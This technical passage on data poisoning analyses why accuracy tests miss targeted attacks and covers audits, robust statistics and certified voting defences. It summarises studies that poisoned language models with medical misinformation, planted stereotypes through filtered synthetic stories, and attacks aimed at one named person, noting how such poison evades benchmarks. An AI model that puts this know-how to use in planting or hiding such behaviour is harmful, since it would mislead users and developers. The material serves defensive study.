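A developer can reduce this noise by testing an earlier, clean model on the same inputs. Chance then matters only for the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two clean training runs differ in this way on 500 inputs, the gap between their error counts has a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22, so the attack's 35 extra errors are only 1.6 standard deviations. With a test set of about 66,000 inputs, the original 0.35-point difference would equal three standard errors, but real differences between training runs would remain and can be just as large.

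If the developer looks at the 50 group members separately, the attack is obvious. A clean model would make about 5 errors on them, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the chance that it makes 40 or more is about 4 in 10³¹.

The developer may also check a broader category that happens to contain the group. The attack still adds 35 errors, but the noise in the error count grows with the square root of the category's size.

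| Test inputs in the category | Errors before | Errors after | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rise in errors, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 70 | 16.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 85 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 235 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,035 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

A category ten times the size of the group is still narrow enough to reveal this attack.

### When nobody knows which group to check

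A developer who has no particular group in mind can test many, such as the 2,736 census groups in Rose and colleagues' study, but testing so many produces false alarms. If the developer flags any group of 50 with at least 10 errors, a group on which the model's true accuracy is still 90% has a 2.5% chance of being flagged, which means about 245 false alarms among 10,000 such groups.

The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of groups. Flagging any one group then requires stronger evidence.

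| Groups tested | Errors out of 50 needed to flag a group | Chance of catching a fall from 90% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.4% |

A group whose accuracy falls to 20% would stand out even among a trillion candidate groups, but moderate damage would be missed, as would any damage to very small groups. If the test set contains five members of a group, the model would get all five wrong by chance with probability 1 in 100,000, which is not rare enough when there are 10,000 candidate groups. The correction for testing many groups is stricter than necessary when the groups overlap heavily, but some correction is still needed.

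These calculations also assume that a clean model is equally accurate on every group, which is rarely true. In the CelebA photographs discussed earlier, ordinary training gave only 41% accuracy on blond men, the worst-off group, because the data contain few of them. A low score on one group is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the developer knows how accurate a clean model would be on that group.

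### One input, or a trigger nobody knows

If the attack targets a single input, there is no subgroup whose accuracy can be measured. The test set probably doesn't contain the target, and if it does, the attack adds one error to about 1,000 others. Testing similar inputs doesn't help much, because a successful attack may not change the model's predictions on them, and success varies widely from one target to another.

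A developer who knew the trigger could confirm the attack with a few dozen images, since the attack may work on every input that carries the trigger. But ordinary test images don't contain it, and if the developer doesn't know the trigger, there are too many possibilities to try. A patch of three by three pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁶⁵ forms. The model may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which would make a search easier, but an accuracy test doesn't search for triggers.

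### Trucks that a network hears as cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a small neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the data and about a quarter of the training trucks. Over three training runs, the poisoned network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars on average, and its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean network's.

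Overall accuracy is a poor measure for these data, because a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%. Dahme argues that accuracy monitoring cannot reveal attacks on rare classes, since overall accuracy can't fall by more than the class's share of the data. That limit follows from the weighting formula given earlier, but a fall of 2.7 points can still exceed sampling noise. Dahme reports a success rate of 94.87% for one run, which is 37 out of 39, so the test set seems to have contained 39 trucks and about 1,400 recordings in all. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 37 of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, or three standard errors. In a test set of 10,000 recordings, the same fall would be about eight standard errors.

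Overall accuracy didn't fall, so either the clean network already got many trucks wrong or the poisoned one did better on other vehicles. Dahme doesn't report the clean network's accuracy on trucks, so the drop caused by the attack may be well below 96 points. Some of the counts are also doubtful, since the largest attack relabelled 192 trucks but, according to the paper, about 182 were available for training.

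In a second experiment, Dahme also stamped a white square on the spectrograms, the images of sound that the network receives. The poisoned network misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square, so the trigger had no additional effect. Dahme lists per-class accuracy as a check that catches relabelling but not triggers. Here it would have caught both, because the network also misclassified trucks without the square. It would miss a trigger attack that didn't change accuracy on unmarked trucks.

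### Medical misinformation

Language models can answer questions on any subject, so a benchmark tests only a small part of what they do. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced one in every 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team worked, one example was a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

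The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, but they were more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

Test noise could hide such an attack. On MedQA, a common benchmark of medical exam questions, the score of a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the model got every question wrong on a topic that made up 1% of the test, its score would fall by only 0.8 points.

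Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used far more poison. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on summaries of 1,000 hospital notes and asked it whether each of 200 other patients should receive a COVID-19 vaccine. The model recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Two similar attacks made models recommend a dangerous drug combination or unnecessary scans. The table gives each model's accuracy on three medical benchmarks, in per cent, first for the clean version and then for the poisoned one.

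| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Tests and scans | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as on the same level, but the vaccine model's drop on MedMCQA and the drug model's drop on PubMedQA are both more than three times the standard error of the difference. Even so, a developer would have had trouble acting on these drops. The poisoned drug model's 61.2% on PubMedQA is almost the same as the 61.6% of a clean model fine-tuned for another task. It looks low only next to the score of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, which a developer with poisoned data doesn't have.

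Even when a test asks about the right subject, the answers can be hard to interpret without a reference. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, recommended it for 8%. A developer who saw only Llama-2's answers might well have suspected an attack.

### One fact, task or group

Poisoning sometimes lowers benchmark scores. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four language models on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and replaced the truth with a plausible falsehood in part of that text. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Scores on alignment benchmarks changed little, but commonsense reasoning got worse. These shares of false text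 are far larger than those in most poisoning experiments, so the study is weak evidence about whether a small attack would lower any general score.

The poem attack used a smaller dose and separated the attacked behavior from benchmark accuracy more clearly. In it, 10 poisoned examples made models mention a chosen year or country. Sun and colleagues found that no model's score on MMLU, HellaSwag or ARC, which are all multiple-choice benchmarks, moved by more than 3.4 points. None of these tests asks for a poem, so they don't measure the attacked task, and making them longer wouldn't help.

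Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, planted stereotypes in a model using text that never mentions the stereotyped group. They instructed another model, whose safety training had been weakened, to assume a stereotype such as "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous" and write stories on unrelated subjects. They then deleted every story that mentioned the group and fine-tuned the first model on about 3,700 of the rest.

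The attack's effect was measured with BBQ, a set of questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so the right reply is "unknown". The bias score is essentially the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for Muslims rose from 2.4 to 48.8. The change was narrow. At an earlier checkpoint of the same model, the score had risen by 31.7 for Muslims and fallen by an average of 3.0 for other religious groups.

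Cho and colleagues say that general ability hardly changed, but their evidence is unclear. They report changes of 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Several of these are smaller than the change a single question would make, so the figures may be fractions rather than percentage points. If so, Llama lost 12 points on the science test, and an ordinary benchmark would have revealed that something was wrong without identifying the problem.

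### Testing groups and topics on purpose

The obvious improvement is to report accuracy separately for each group. This takes almost no extra work for classes that already have labels, such as trucks, but other groups need more labelled data. To have a 90% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%, a developer needs about 60 members of the group if it is the only one being tested, and about 200 if it is one of 10,000. If the group makes up 0.5% of inputs, finding that many members means labelling about 12,000 or 40,000 random inputs, respectively. If it makes up 0.01% and is one of 10,000 groups being tested, the developer needs to label about two million.

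Collecting members of the group directly takes much less effort, but someone has to specify the group first. Clustering the test inputs by a network's features, as Jagielski and colleagues' attacker does, avoids the need to specify it. With 100 clusters of about 100 inputs each, an attack like the one in the first example would stand out if most of the group fell into one cluster. The developer would still need a clean model's accuracy on each cluster for comparison.

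A curated test set should also come from a different source than the training data. If an attacker relabels trucks as cars before the developer splits off the test set, some of the test trucks will be mislabeled too, and the poisoned model will be scored as correct for calling them cars. Dahme proposes that each stage of data preparation sign its output cryptographically. This would expose any later change, such as tampering with the label file, but not a label that was already false when the first stage signed.

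For language models, the equivalent of a list of groups is a list of topics, tasks or biases. Cho and colleagues tested a way to screen training data for suspected biases before use. Their method measures how much more likely each training text becomes after a model reads a suspected stereotype, and compares this with the effect of 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the stereotype about Muslims but only one of six with the stereotype about male leaders. Its threshold allows a false alarm in up to one test in 200, so screening for 1,000 possible biases could produce about five false alarms.

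*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit of the finished model instead. The audit compares the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's on a fixed list of tasks to find tasks where new content appears. In tests on more than 200 models, it usually found the attacked task, with few false alarms. However, the attacked task has to be on the list, and harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers. An attacker can avoid detection by choosing content that the base model already tends to produce.

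Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, and their figures imply that about one in five flagged answers was harmless. The method doesn't require guessing which medical topic the attacker chose, but it only works in a field that has such a database.

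Opinions about a particular person have no such reference to be checked against. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes an attack that makes a model speak negatively about one named individual and neutrally about everyone else. The person's name is the trigger, so a search for strange words or phrases finds nothing. A developer could ask the model about a thousand public figures, but this would miss a target who isn't famous.

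## Can robust statistics measure harm to one prediction or one group?

An audit can miss a target that nobody thought to list. Robust statistics can instead calculate how far bad data could move a given answer. Hampel's influence function applies to any quantity T computed from data. The bounds discussed so far take T to be the parameters or the average loss, but T can also be the prediction at one input or the average prediction for one group. The same tools then measure localized harm, and for some models they also limit it. They are less reliable for large amounts of coordinated poison, deep networks, and inputs unlike the training data.

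### One example and one prediction

Take least squares, and write Σ for the matrix E[xxᵀ], which describes how much the clean inputs vary in each direction. The parameters β satisfy E[x(y − xᵀβ)] = 0. Now mix in a share η of copies of one example with input z and label v. The new parameters b(η) satisfy

(1 − η) E[x(y − xᵀb(η))] + η z(v − zᵀb(η)) = 0.

Differentiating at η = 0 gives −Σb′(0) + zr = 0, where r = v − zᵀβ is the residual, the gap between the label v and the clean prediction at z. So b′(0) = Σ⁻¹z · r. The prediction at x is xᵀβ, and its influence function is therefore

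IF = (xᵀΣ⁻¹z) · r.

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹z is large when z points in the same direction as x, especially if the clean data vary little in that direction. It is zero when fitting z does not change the prediction at x.

The root-mean-square influence over all clean inputs x is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) · |r|, where zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the *leverage* of z, a measure of how far z lies from the bulk of the data relative to their spread in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the influence at a particular x can be up to √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) times the root-mean-square value. If the d input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, this factor is about √d for a typical x. The influence function of a prediction therefore captures the gap between average error and error on one prediction that the earlier attack on linear regression exploited.

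For example, suppose d is 10,000 and the attacker puts ten copies of x, with labels off by r, among a million examples. The formula gives a change of 0.1r in the model's answer at x, and the exact change is 0.091r. The root-mean-square change over the population is only about 0.001r.

### Limiting the label and the input

The gross-error sensitivity of a least-squares prediction is infinite because the attacker can choose a label that makes the residual r as large as desired, or an input z with very high leverage.

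The Huber loss removes only the first problem. Its estimate solves E[x ψ(y − xᵀβ)] = 0, where ψ(r) equals r up to a cutoff c and stays at c, or −c for negative residuals, beyond it. The same differentiation gives an influence of

(xᵀM⁻¹z) · ψ(r), with M = E[ψ′(y − xᵀβ) xxᵀ].

However wrong the label is, ψ(r) never exceeds c, but xᵀM⁻¹z still grows without limit as z moves away from the data.

*Bounded-influence regression* limits both. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, describe the two main forms. The form that carries the name of Colin Mallows solves

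E[w(x) ψ(y − xᵀβ) x] = 0,

where the weight w(x) falls as leverage rises. If w(x) is at most a/√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) for some constant a, no choice of z and v can move the prediction at a given input beyond a fixed limit. The form named after Schweppe uses w(x) ψ((y − xᵀβ)/w(x)) x instead. When the residual is small the two weights cancel, so an unusual input whose label fits the rest of the data keeps its full weight. The Mallows form discounts such an input anyway and wastes some good data. It has an advantage when the noise is lopsided, because it still recovers the right slopes whatever the inputs are, and the Schweppe form may not.

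*Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation* (Welsch, 1980) shows how much difference this can make on real data. Welsch re-examined a model with 14 coefficients of house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. One tract, number 381, had about ten times the average leverage. Removing it changed the model's prediction for that tract by 1.66 standard errors under least squares and by 1.20 with the Huber loss. Welsch then tried a simple bounded-influence fit. Whenever removing a tract changed its own prediction by more than 0.34 standard errors, the fit gave that tract a weight of 0.34 divided by the change. This reduced the change for tract 381 to 0.13. The largest change for any tract was then 0.75, for a tract that none of the earlier checks had flagged because other influential tracts had hidden it.

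When Welsch removed five of these tracts, about 1% of the data, the estimated effect of crime on house prices grew by 60%, while the estimated effect of pollution hardly changed. A single score for an example's influence can therefore miss harm to the one estimate someone cares about.

Krasker (1980) points out in *Some Comments on the Papers by Welsch and Hill* that unless an influential example turns out to be an error, the analyst doesn't know whether to delete it. Keeping it may bias the model, and deleting it may waste information. A bounded-influence estimator limits its effect without requiring that decision. It also keeps bad examples from pulling the fit towards themselves, so they show up with large residuals.

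### The worst case over all predictions

An attacker may choose any input as the target, so a defender would like one number that covers all of them. Krasker and Welsch used one in a paper of 1982. Let IF(z) now stand for the influence of an example z, including its label, on the whole parameter vector. Suppose that estimates from n clean examples have covariance V/n. The *self-standardized sensitivity* is

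s = sup over z and x of |xᵀIF(z)| / √(xᵀVx).

The numerator is the influence on the prediction at x, and the denominator is the standard error of that prediction, apart from a factor of √n. So s is the largest influence any example can have on any linear prediction, relative to that prediction's standard error. *Optimally Bounded Score Functions for Generalized Linear Models* (Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert, 1985) applies this measure to logistic regression, where xᵀβ is the logarithm of the predicted odds.

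The search over x has a closed form. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

|xᵀIF(z)| = |(V^(1/2)x)ᵀ(V^(−1/2)IF(z))| ≤ √(xᵀVx) · √(IF(z)ᵀV⁻¹IF(z)),

with equality when x is proportional to V⁻¹IF(z). Therefore

s² = sup over z of IF(z)ᵀV⁻¹IF(z).

For least squares with noise of standard deviation σ, V is σ²Σ⁻¹ and IF(z) is Σ⁻¹z · r, so an example has its largest effect, relative to the standard error, on the prediction at its own input, x = z. Welsch calculated this effect for each census tract.

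If s is at most b, then to first order m bad examples among n can move any prediction by at most mb/√n standard errors. Krasker and Welsch's estimator guarantees such a bound by shrinking an example's contribution to the fit whenever its residual and leverage are too large together. The analyst chooses b, but cannot make it as small as desired. In the standard theory, V is the average of IF(z)IF(z)ᵀ over clean examples, and so

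E[IF(z)ᵀV⁻¹IF(z)] = trace(V⁻¹ E[IF(z)IF(z)ᵀ]) = trace(I) = d,

where d is the number of parameters. The largest value can't be below the average, so s is at least √d. In the Boston model, this means that removing one tract must be able to move some prediction by at least √14/√506 ≈ 0.17 standard errors. Welsch's cutoff of 0.34 was about twice that.

The limit matters much more in high dimensions. With 10,000 parameters, s is at least 100, so 100 bad examples among a million (η = 0.01%) can move some prediction by ten standard errors. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the estimator treats all directions alike, every target prediction can be moved this far. One standard error is then about 0.1σ at a typical input, so ten standard errors is about σ. For the Huber loss with its usual cutoff of 1.345σ, the attacker can shift the prediction at x by about 1.6σ using 100 copies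 of x with labels that are far off. The leverage weights don't prevent this, because x is an ordinary input. The mean squared error on fresh inputs rises by only about 0.0003σ².

Estimators that search over all directions do far better in theory. With plenty of data, their error at x is of order ση√d, which is about 0.01σ here. They can avoid the √d limit because the usual link between influence and variance doesn't hold for them, but there may be no fast way to compute them. Classical bounded-influence regression stops a single extreme example from ruining a prediction, but gives weak protection against many moderate examples aimed at the same target.

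A smaller b also reduces accuracy on clean data. Stefanski and colleagues show that if a most accurate estimator exists for a given b, it has Krasker and Welsch's form, but they knew of no case with two or more parameters where its existence had been shown. Künsch and colleagues mention an alternative that directly limits influence on predicted values, and say it discounts suspect examples much more severely.

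Robust estimators can reduce the weight given to honest people's data. Stefanski and colleagues fitted a model of participation in the US Food Stamp Program to 150 elderly people, 24 of whom took part. Their estimator gave a weight of 0.21 to the non-participant with the lowest income, 0.76 to the participant with the highest, and full weight to everyone else. The low-income record may have been an error or the sample's only example of a rare group, and the estimator, like the poison filters described earlier, can't distinguish the two.

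### One bound for every input

In linear regression, a bound on the parameters must be multiplied by the length of x to get a bound on the prediction, and x can be long. Kernel methods can avoid this. They learn a function f by minimising

average loss + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is a norm that penalises complicated functions. The predictions satisfy f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩, in which the *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. By Cauchy–Schwarz, for any two functions f and g,

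|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ κ‖f − g‖,

where κ is the largest value of √k(x, x). For the popular Gaussian kernel, κ is 1. If poison can't move f far in the norm, it can't move the prediction at any input far either.

The remaining step is to limit the movement in the norm. According to *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), for a bounded continuous kernel and suitably smooth convex losses, the influence function is bounded if and only if the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, with some constant L. The squared loss is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit as the error grows. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) bounds the influence by 2Lκ/λ in the norm and by 2Lκ²/λ for any single prediction.

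For smooth convex losses, a short argument gives half these values and covers any amount of poison.

1. Each example pulls on f with a force of at most Lκ, so replacing a share η of the data distribution changes the total pull by at most 2ηLκ.
2. The penalty resists with a force that grows by 2λ for every unit that f moves.
3. The two balance before f has moved more than ηLκ/λ, so no prediction moves by more than ηLκ²/λ.

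With the logistic loss (L = 1), a Gaussian kernel, λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1%, no prediction's score can change by more than 0.1. An attacker therefore can't flip a prediction whose clean score is more than 0.1 from zero, even for an input that carries a trigger.

A smaller λ lets the model learn finer detail, and developers normally reduce it as they collect more data, but reducing it weakens the bound. At λ = 0.0001, the limit on the shift in a prediction is 10, which is enough to flip almost any prediction. Fitting a separate model to each region, as localized support vector machines do, also weakens the bound, because the attacker can put all the poison into one region.

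### Which examples does a conclusion depend on?

An influence function can also identify the examples that a particular result depends on most. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) does this by dropping data rather than adding it. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) describes the steps and applies the method to studies of gene activity.

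1. Choose a quantity φ that is negative on the full data and would become positive if the conclusion changed.
2. Use influence functions to estimate how much φ would rise if one dropped each example.
3. Sort the examples by this estimate, and add up the largest until the total would make φ positive.

One measure of robustness is the share of examples that must be dropped to change a result. An analyst can check a selected set of examples by dropping it and refitting the model once. The worst-case change from dropping that many examples is at least as large as the change seen after refitting. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from high-profile economics studies, even when the standard errors were small.

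A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose a million measurements from a normal distribution have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 20 standard errors above zero, so sampling error can't explain it. Yet dropping the largest 1% of the measurements lowers the mean by about 0.027, making it negative. More data shrinks the standard error but not the effect of dropping 1%.

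To measure the risk to one prediction, let φ be the score at x, with its sign chosen so that φ becomes positive when the label changes. Earlier studies measured this risk by counting how many training points must be removed to flip an image or text classifier's answer. In least squares with d = 10,000, dropping the 1% of examples with the largest values of (xᵀΣ⁻¹z) · r moves the prediction at a typical x by about 4σ, while the root-mean-square change over other inputs is about 0.04σ. An attacker can therefore greatly change one chosen prediction by deleting examples, without adding or altering any data.

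### A guarantee for each group

For a group, T can be the average prediction over its members. In least squares, the influence of an example z on this average is (mᵀΣ⁻¹z) · r, where m is the group's mean input. The example need not belong to the group, so bad data about one kind of person can change the model's predictions for another.

Hu and colleagues call a learner *multigroup robust* if the harm to each group is limited by the changes to that group's own data. Fix a list of groups, which may overlap. Let f be the model trained on n clean examples, and f′ the model trained on any altered dataset, with both giving predictions between 0 and 1. With high probability over the clean inputs, the learner must satisfy, for every group C on the list,

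|E[(f(x) − f′(x)) · 1{x ∈ C}]| ≤ ΔY/n + ΔX/n + ε.

Here ΔY is the change in the number of group members with label 1, ΔX is the number of group inputs the attacker added or removed, and ε is a small tolerance. If the attacker doesn't change the group's data, only ε remains.

Choosing the rule with the fewest training errors fails this test. In the earlier half-and-half example, a learner trained on 10,000 labels, 5,010 of them ones, predicts 1 for everyone. If the attacker changes 11 of the ones to zeros, it predicts 0 for everyone. The average prediction for people whose label is 0 moves from 1 to 0, even though the attacker changed none of their data. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 and the right side is ε.

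### Matching the average label in every group

A learner that ignores its data and always gives the same model is multigroup robust but useless. Training a separate model for each group also works if there are few groups and they don't overlap, though each model then learns from less data. Hu and colleagues use a property from the study of fairness instead. A model is *multiaccurate* if, for every group on the list,

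|E[(y − f(x)) · 1{x ∈ C}]| ≤ ε.

In other words, its average prediction in each group matches the average label there.

Suppose f is multiaccurate on the clean training set, f′ is multiaccurate on the altered one, and the two sets contain the same data about group C. Then each model's average prediction on C is close to the group's average label, so the two averages are close to each other. If the group's data changed, the gap grows by at most the amount of the change. This holds for the training examples, and it carries over to the population if the learner chooses from a limited enough set of models.

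Nearly the same property is also necessary. If all the training labels were changed to 0 or all to 1, any multigroup robust learner that gets the overall average label right on clean data would have to predict about 0 or about 1 for nearly everyone. Robustness limits how far the average prediction of the model trained on the real labels can be from each of these extremes in a group, and the two limits together force it to match the group's average label.

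To make an existing model multiaccurate, the developer repeats one correction:

1. Find a listed group for which the left side of the multiaccuracy condition, computed on the training data, exceeds ε.
2. Move all the predictions for that group by ε towards the average label, keeping them between 0 and 1.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error on the training data by at least ε², so there can be at most 1/ε² of them. In the half-and-half example, the poisoned model predicts 0 for everyone. The corrections raise the predictions almost to 1 for people whose label is 1 and leave the others at 0.

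### Tests on census data

Hu and colleagues tried this on 2018 census survey data from Louisiana, with groups defined by race and sex. In the main test, models predicted from 20,667 records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers relabelled white men with lower incomes as earning more. This moved the average predictions of logistic regression and a small neural network away from the true averages for white women and for Black men and women, whose data hadn't changed. After the corrections, the average error in these groups stayed low at every level of poisoning, and accuracy was about the same as the original model's.

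A more deliberate attack targeted white women but added only mislabelled white men with similar records. It distorted the ordinary models even when each chosen record appeared once or twice, and the corrections again prevented this. Decision trees and XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, were already largely robust because they could split the data by race and sex. When the task was to predict public health insurance, the attack substantially harmed only logistic regression.

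These results are better than the theorem guarantees. With only four groups and ε = 0.01, the theorem needs more than 100 million examples, and it still allows the left side of the robustness condition to reach about 0.04 when none of the group's data is poisoned. The average prediction for a group that makes up a fraction p of the population can therefore change by about 0.04/p. That is 20 percentage points for a fifth of the population, and for a group of 4% or less the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments also weighted error by group size, so they show little about small groups. Asian residents made up 2% of the records, so their error could never exceed 0.02, however badly the model performed for them. The researchers left them out of the main comparisons for this reason.

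The guarantee also covers the average prediction, not the number of mistakes. If half of a group has the label 1, a model that gets every member wrong can still have the right average. To protect people within the group, the developer must list smaller groups, such as women with a particular job. Listing more groups takes little extra data, since a list of a million groups needs only about seven times as many examples as a list of four. But someone still has to define the groups, and a group of one input is far too small for the bound to be useful.

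Multigroup robustness gives a weaker guarantee when an attacker poisons the group's own data, as most subpopulation attacks do. If an attacker relabels a tenth of a group's training examples, the group's average prediction can move by up to 10 percentage points, plus the tolerance. If the attacker instead adds one poisoned example for every two clean members, all labeled 1, the bound no longer limits the change. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks typically added one or two poisoned examples per clean member.

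### Many bad examples at once

Influence functions are derivatives, so they can be badly wrong when poison changes the fit a lot. In least squares this happens much earlier for one prediction than for the average. If a share η of the data are copies of x with labels off by r, the formula predicts a shift of ηdr at x, for inputs with d independent standard normal coordinates. The exact shift is

ηdr / (1 − η + ηd).

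With d = 10,000 and η = 1%, the formula gives a shift of 100r, but the prediction can't move past the poisoned label, and the exact shift is 0.99r. The approximation is accurate only when η is well below 1/d, which is 0.01% here.

A defender who starts from the poisoned model has the opposite problem. The model now nearly fits the bad labels, leaving residuals of only about 0.01r. The bad examples have also made inputs in the direction of x common, which lowers their leverage. The influence formula estimates that removing all the bad examples would move the prediction by about 0.01r, a hundred times too little. If r is 3σ, about one honest example in a hundred looks as influential as a poisoned one. Refitting without the selected examples correctly measures their effect, but the influence ranking may have selected the wrong ones.

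Welsch saw a mild form of this in the Boston data, where influential tracts masked one another. He recommends removing examples in sets and choosing the sets by refitting repeatedly. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* notes that the approximation is best for small sets, and argues that a conclusion that takes many deletions to overturn is robust anyway. That is reasonable when errors are accidental, but if an attacker has added many examples that support each other, those examples can make a conclusion look robust.

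Influence is also harder to estimate for deep networks, because the derivation assumes that training always reaches the same minimum and that the parameters move smoothly when the data change slightly. A network has many minima, and which one it reaches depends on its random starting weights. In the gradient-matching experiments, the same poison often changed the prediction in some training runs but not in others, so there is no single influence to calculate. The influence-based attacks of Koh and Liang and of Jagielski and colleagues also did well on models that trained only a last layer, where the theory applies. A small estimated influence is therefore weak evidence that a deep network's prediction is safe, though these results don't prove that influence estimates fail for large networks.

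### Inputs that the clean data don't cover

The formula (xᵀΣ⁻¹z) · r contains the inverse of Σ, which becomes very large in directions where the clean data hardly vary. In the earlier trigger example, the third coordinate was always zero in clean data and the trigger added 0.1 to it. If that coordinate instead had a standard deviation of 0.001 in clean data, the trigger alone would give an input a leverage of about (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000. As the standard deviation shrinks to zero, the leverage grows without limit. At zero, Σ has no inverse, so the influence function doesn't exist.

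Self-standardized sensitivity hides this problem because it measures influence relative to each prediction's standard error. The standard error at the triggered input also grows without limit, so s can be small even when the prediction there shifts enormously. A developer would need to look at the standard error itself, which requires knowing which inputs to check.

A penalty on the weights makes the sensitivity finite again. For example, adding λ‖β‖² to the average squared loss replaces Σ with Σ + λI in the term xᵀΣ⁻¹z. If the poisoned examples carry the same trigger, the trigger contributes at most 0.1²/λ to that term, which is 1 at λ = 0.01 and 1,000 at λ = 0.00001. As with kernels, the penalty that protects the triggered input also limits how well the model can use small but real differences between clean inputs.

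## What can be guaranteed for a single prediction?

The kernel bound covers every prediction at once, but it protects little unless the penalty on complicated functions is heavy. A developer can instead seek a *certificate* for a single input, which is a proven number of training examples that an attacker could change without altering the prediction there. Most certificates come from voting learners like those of Hanneke and colleagues, who used the vote to bound the share of inputs at risk. Counting the votes at one input gives a bound for that input, without assumptions about the data distribution.

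### Splitting the data and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the vote into a practical method for neural networks.

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k parts the example joins.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in sorted order, so that the same part always produces the same model.
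3. For a new input, let every model vote, and answer with the label that gets the most votes. If labels tie, choose the one that comes first in a fixed order.

Each example must be assigned to a part based on that example alone. If the developer assigned examples in order of arrival, one inserted example would shift all later ones into different parts and could change every model. When a hash of each example determines its part, inserting or deleting an example affects only one part and therefore at most one vote. The proof assumes that an attacker who changes a part can make its model give any answer.

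Suppose that 250 models vote on an image, with 160 votes for "cat", 70 for "dog" and 20 for other labels. Each change can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead of 90 by two. After 45 changes, both labels have 115 votes. If "cat" comes first in the fixed order, the answer survives 45 changes. If "dog" comes first, it survives only 44. In general, if the winner c has n_c votes, the certificate is

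⌊ (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1{c′ < c})) / 2 ⌋,

where c′ < c means that c′ comes first in the order.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A lead of 90 votes therefore protects the prediction against only 22 alterations.

The developer never sees the clean data, but the theorem also applies starting from the possibly poisoned data. If the vote on that data has a certificate of 45, and the attacker made at most 45 changes, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The developer still has to judge how many changes an attacker could have made.

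A certificate for a single prediction doesn't require the input to resemble the clean data. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that such certificates also cover triggers, provided the trigger alone doesn't fool a clean model. A model's capacity to memorize doesn't weaken the bound, because the bound already assumes the attacker fully controls every model whose part of the training data contains poison.

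The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The certified number is the median, so half of all test images got a correct answer that survives at least that many changes.

| Data | Parts | What the attacker changes | Clean accuracy | Certified changes | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | Any example | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | Any example | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
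| CIFAR-10 | 250 | Any example | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | Any example | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Labels only | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |

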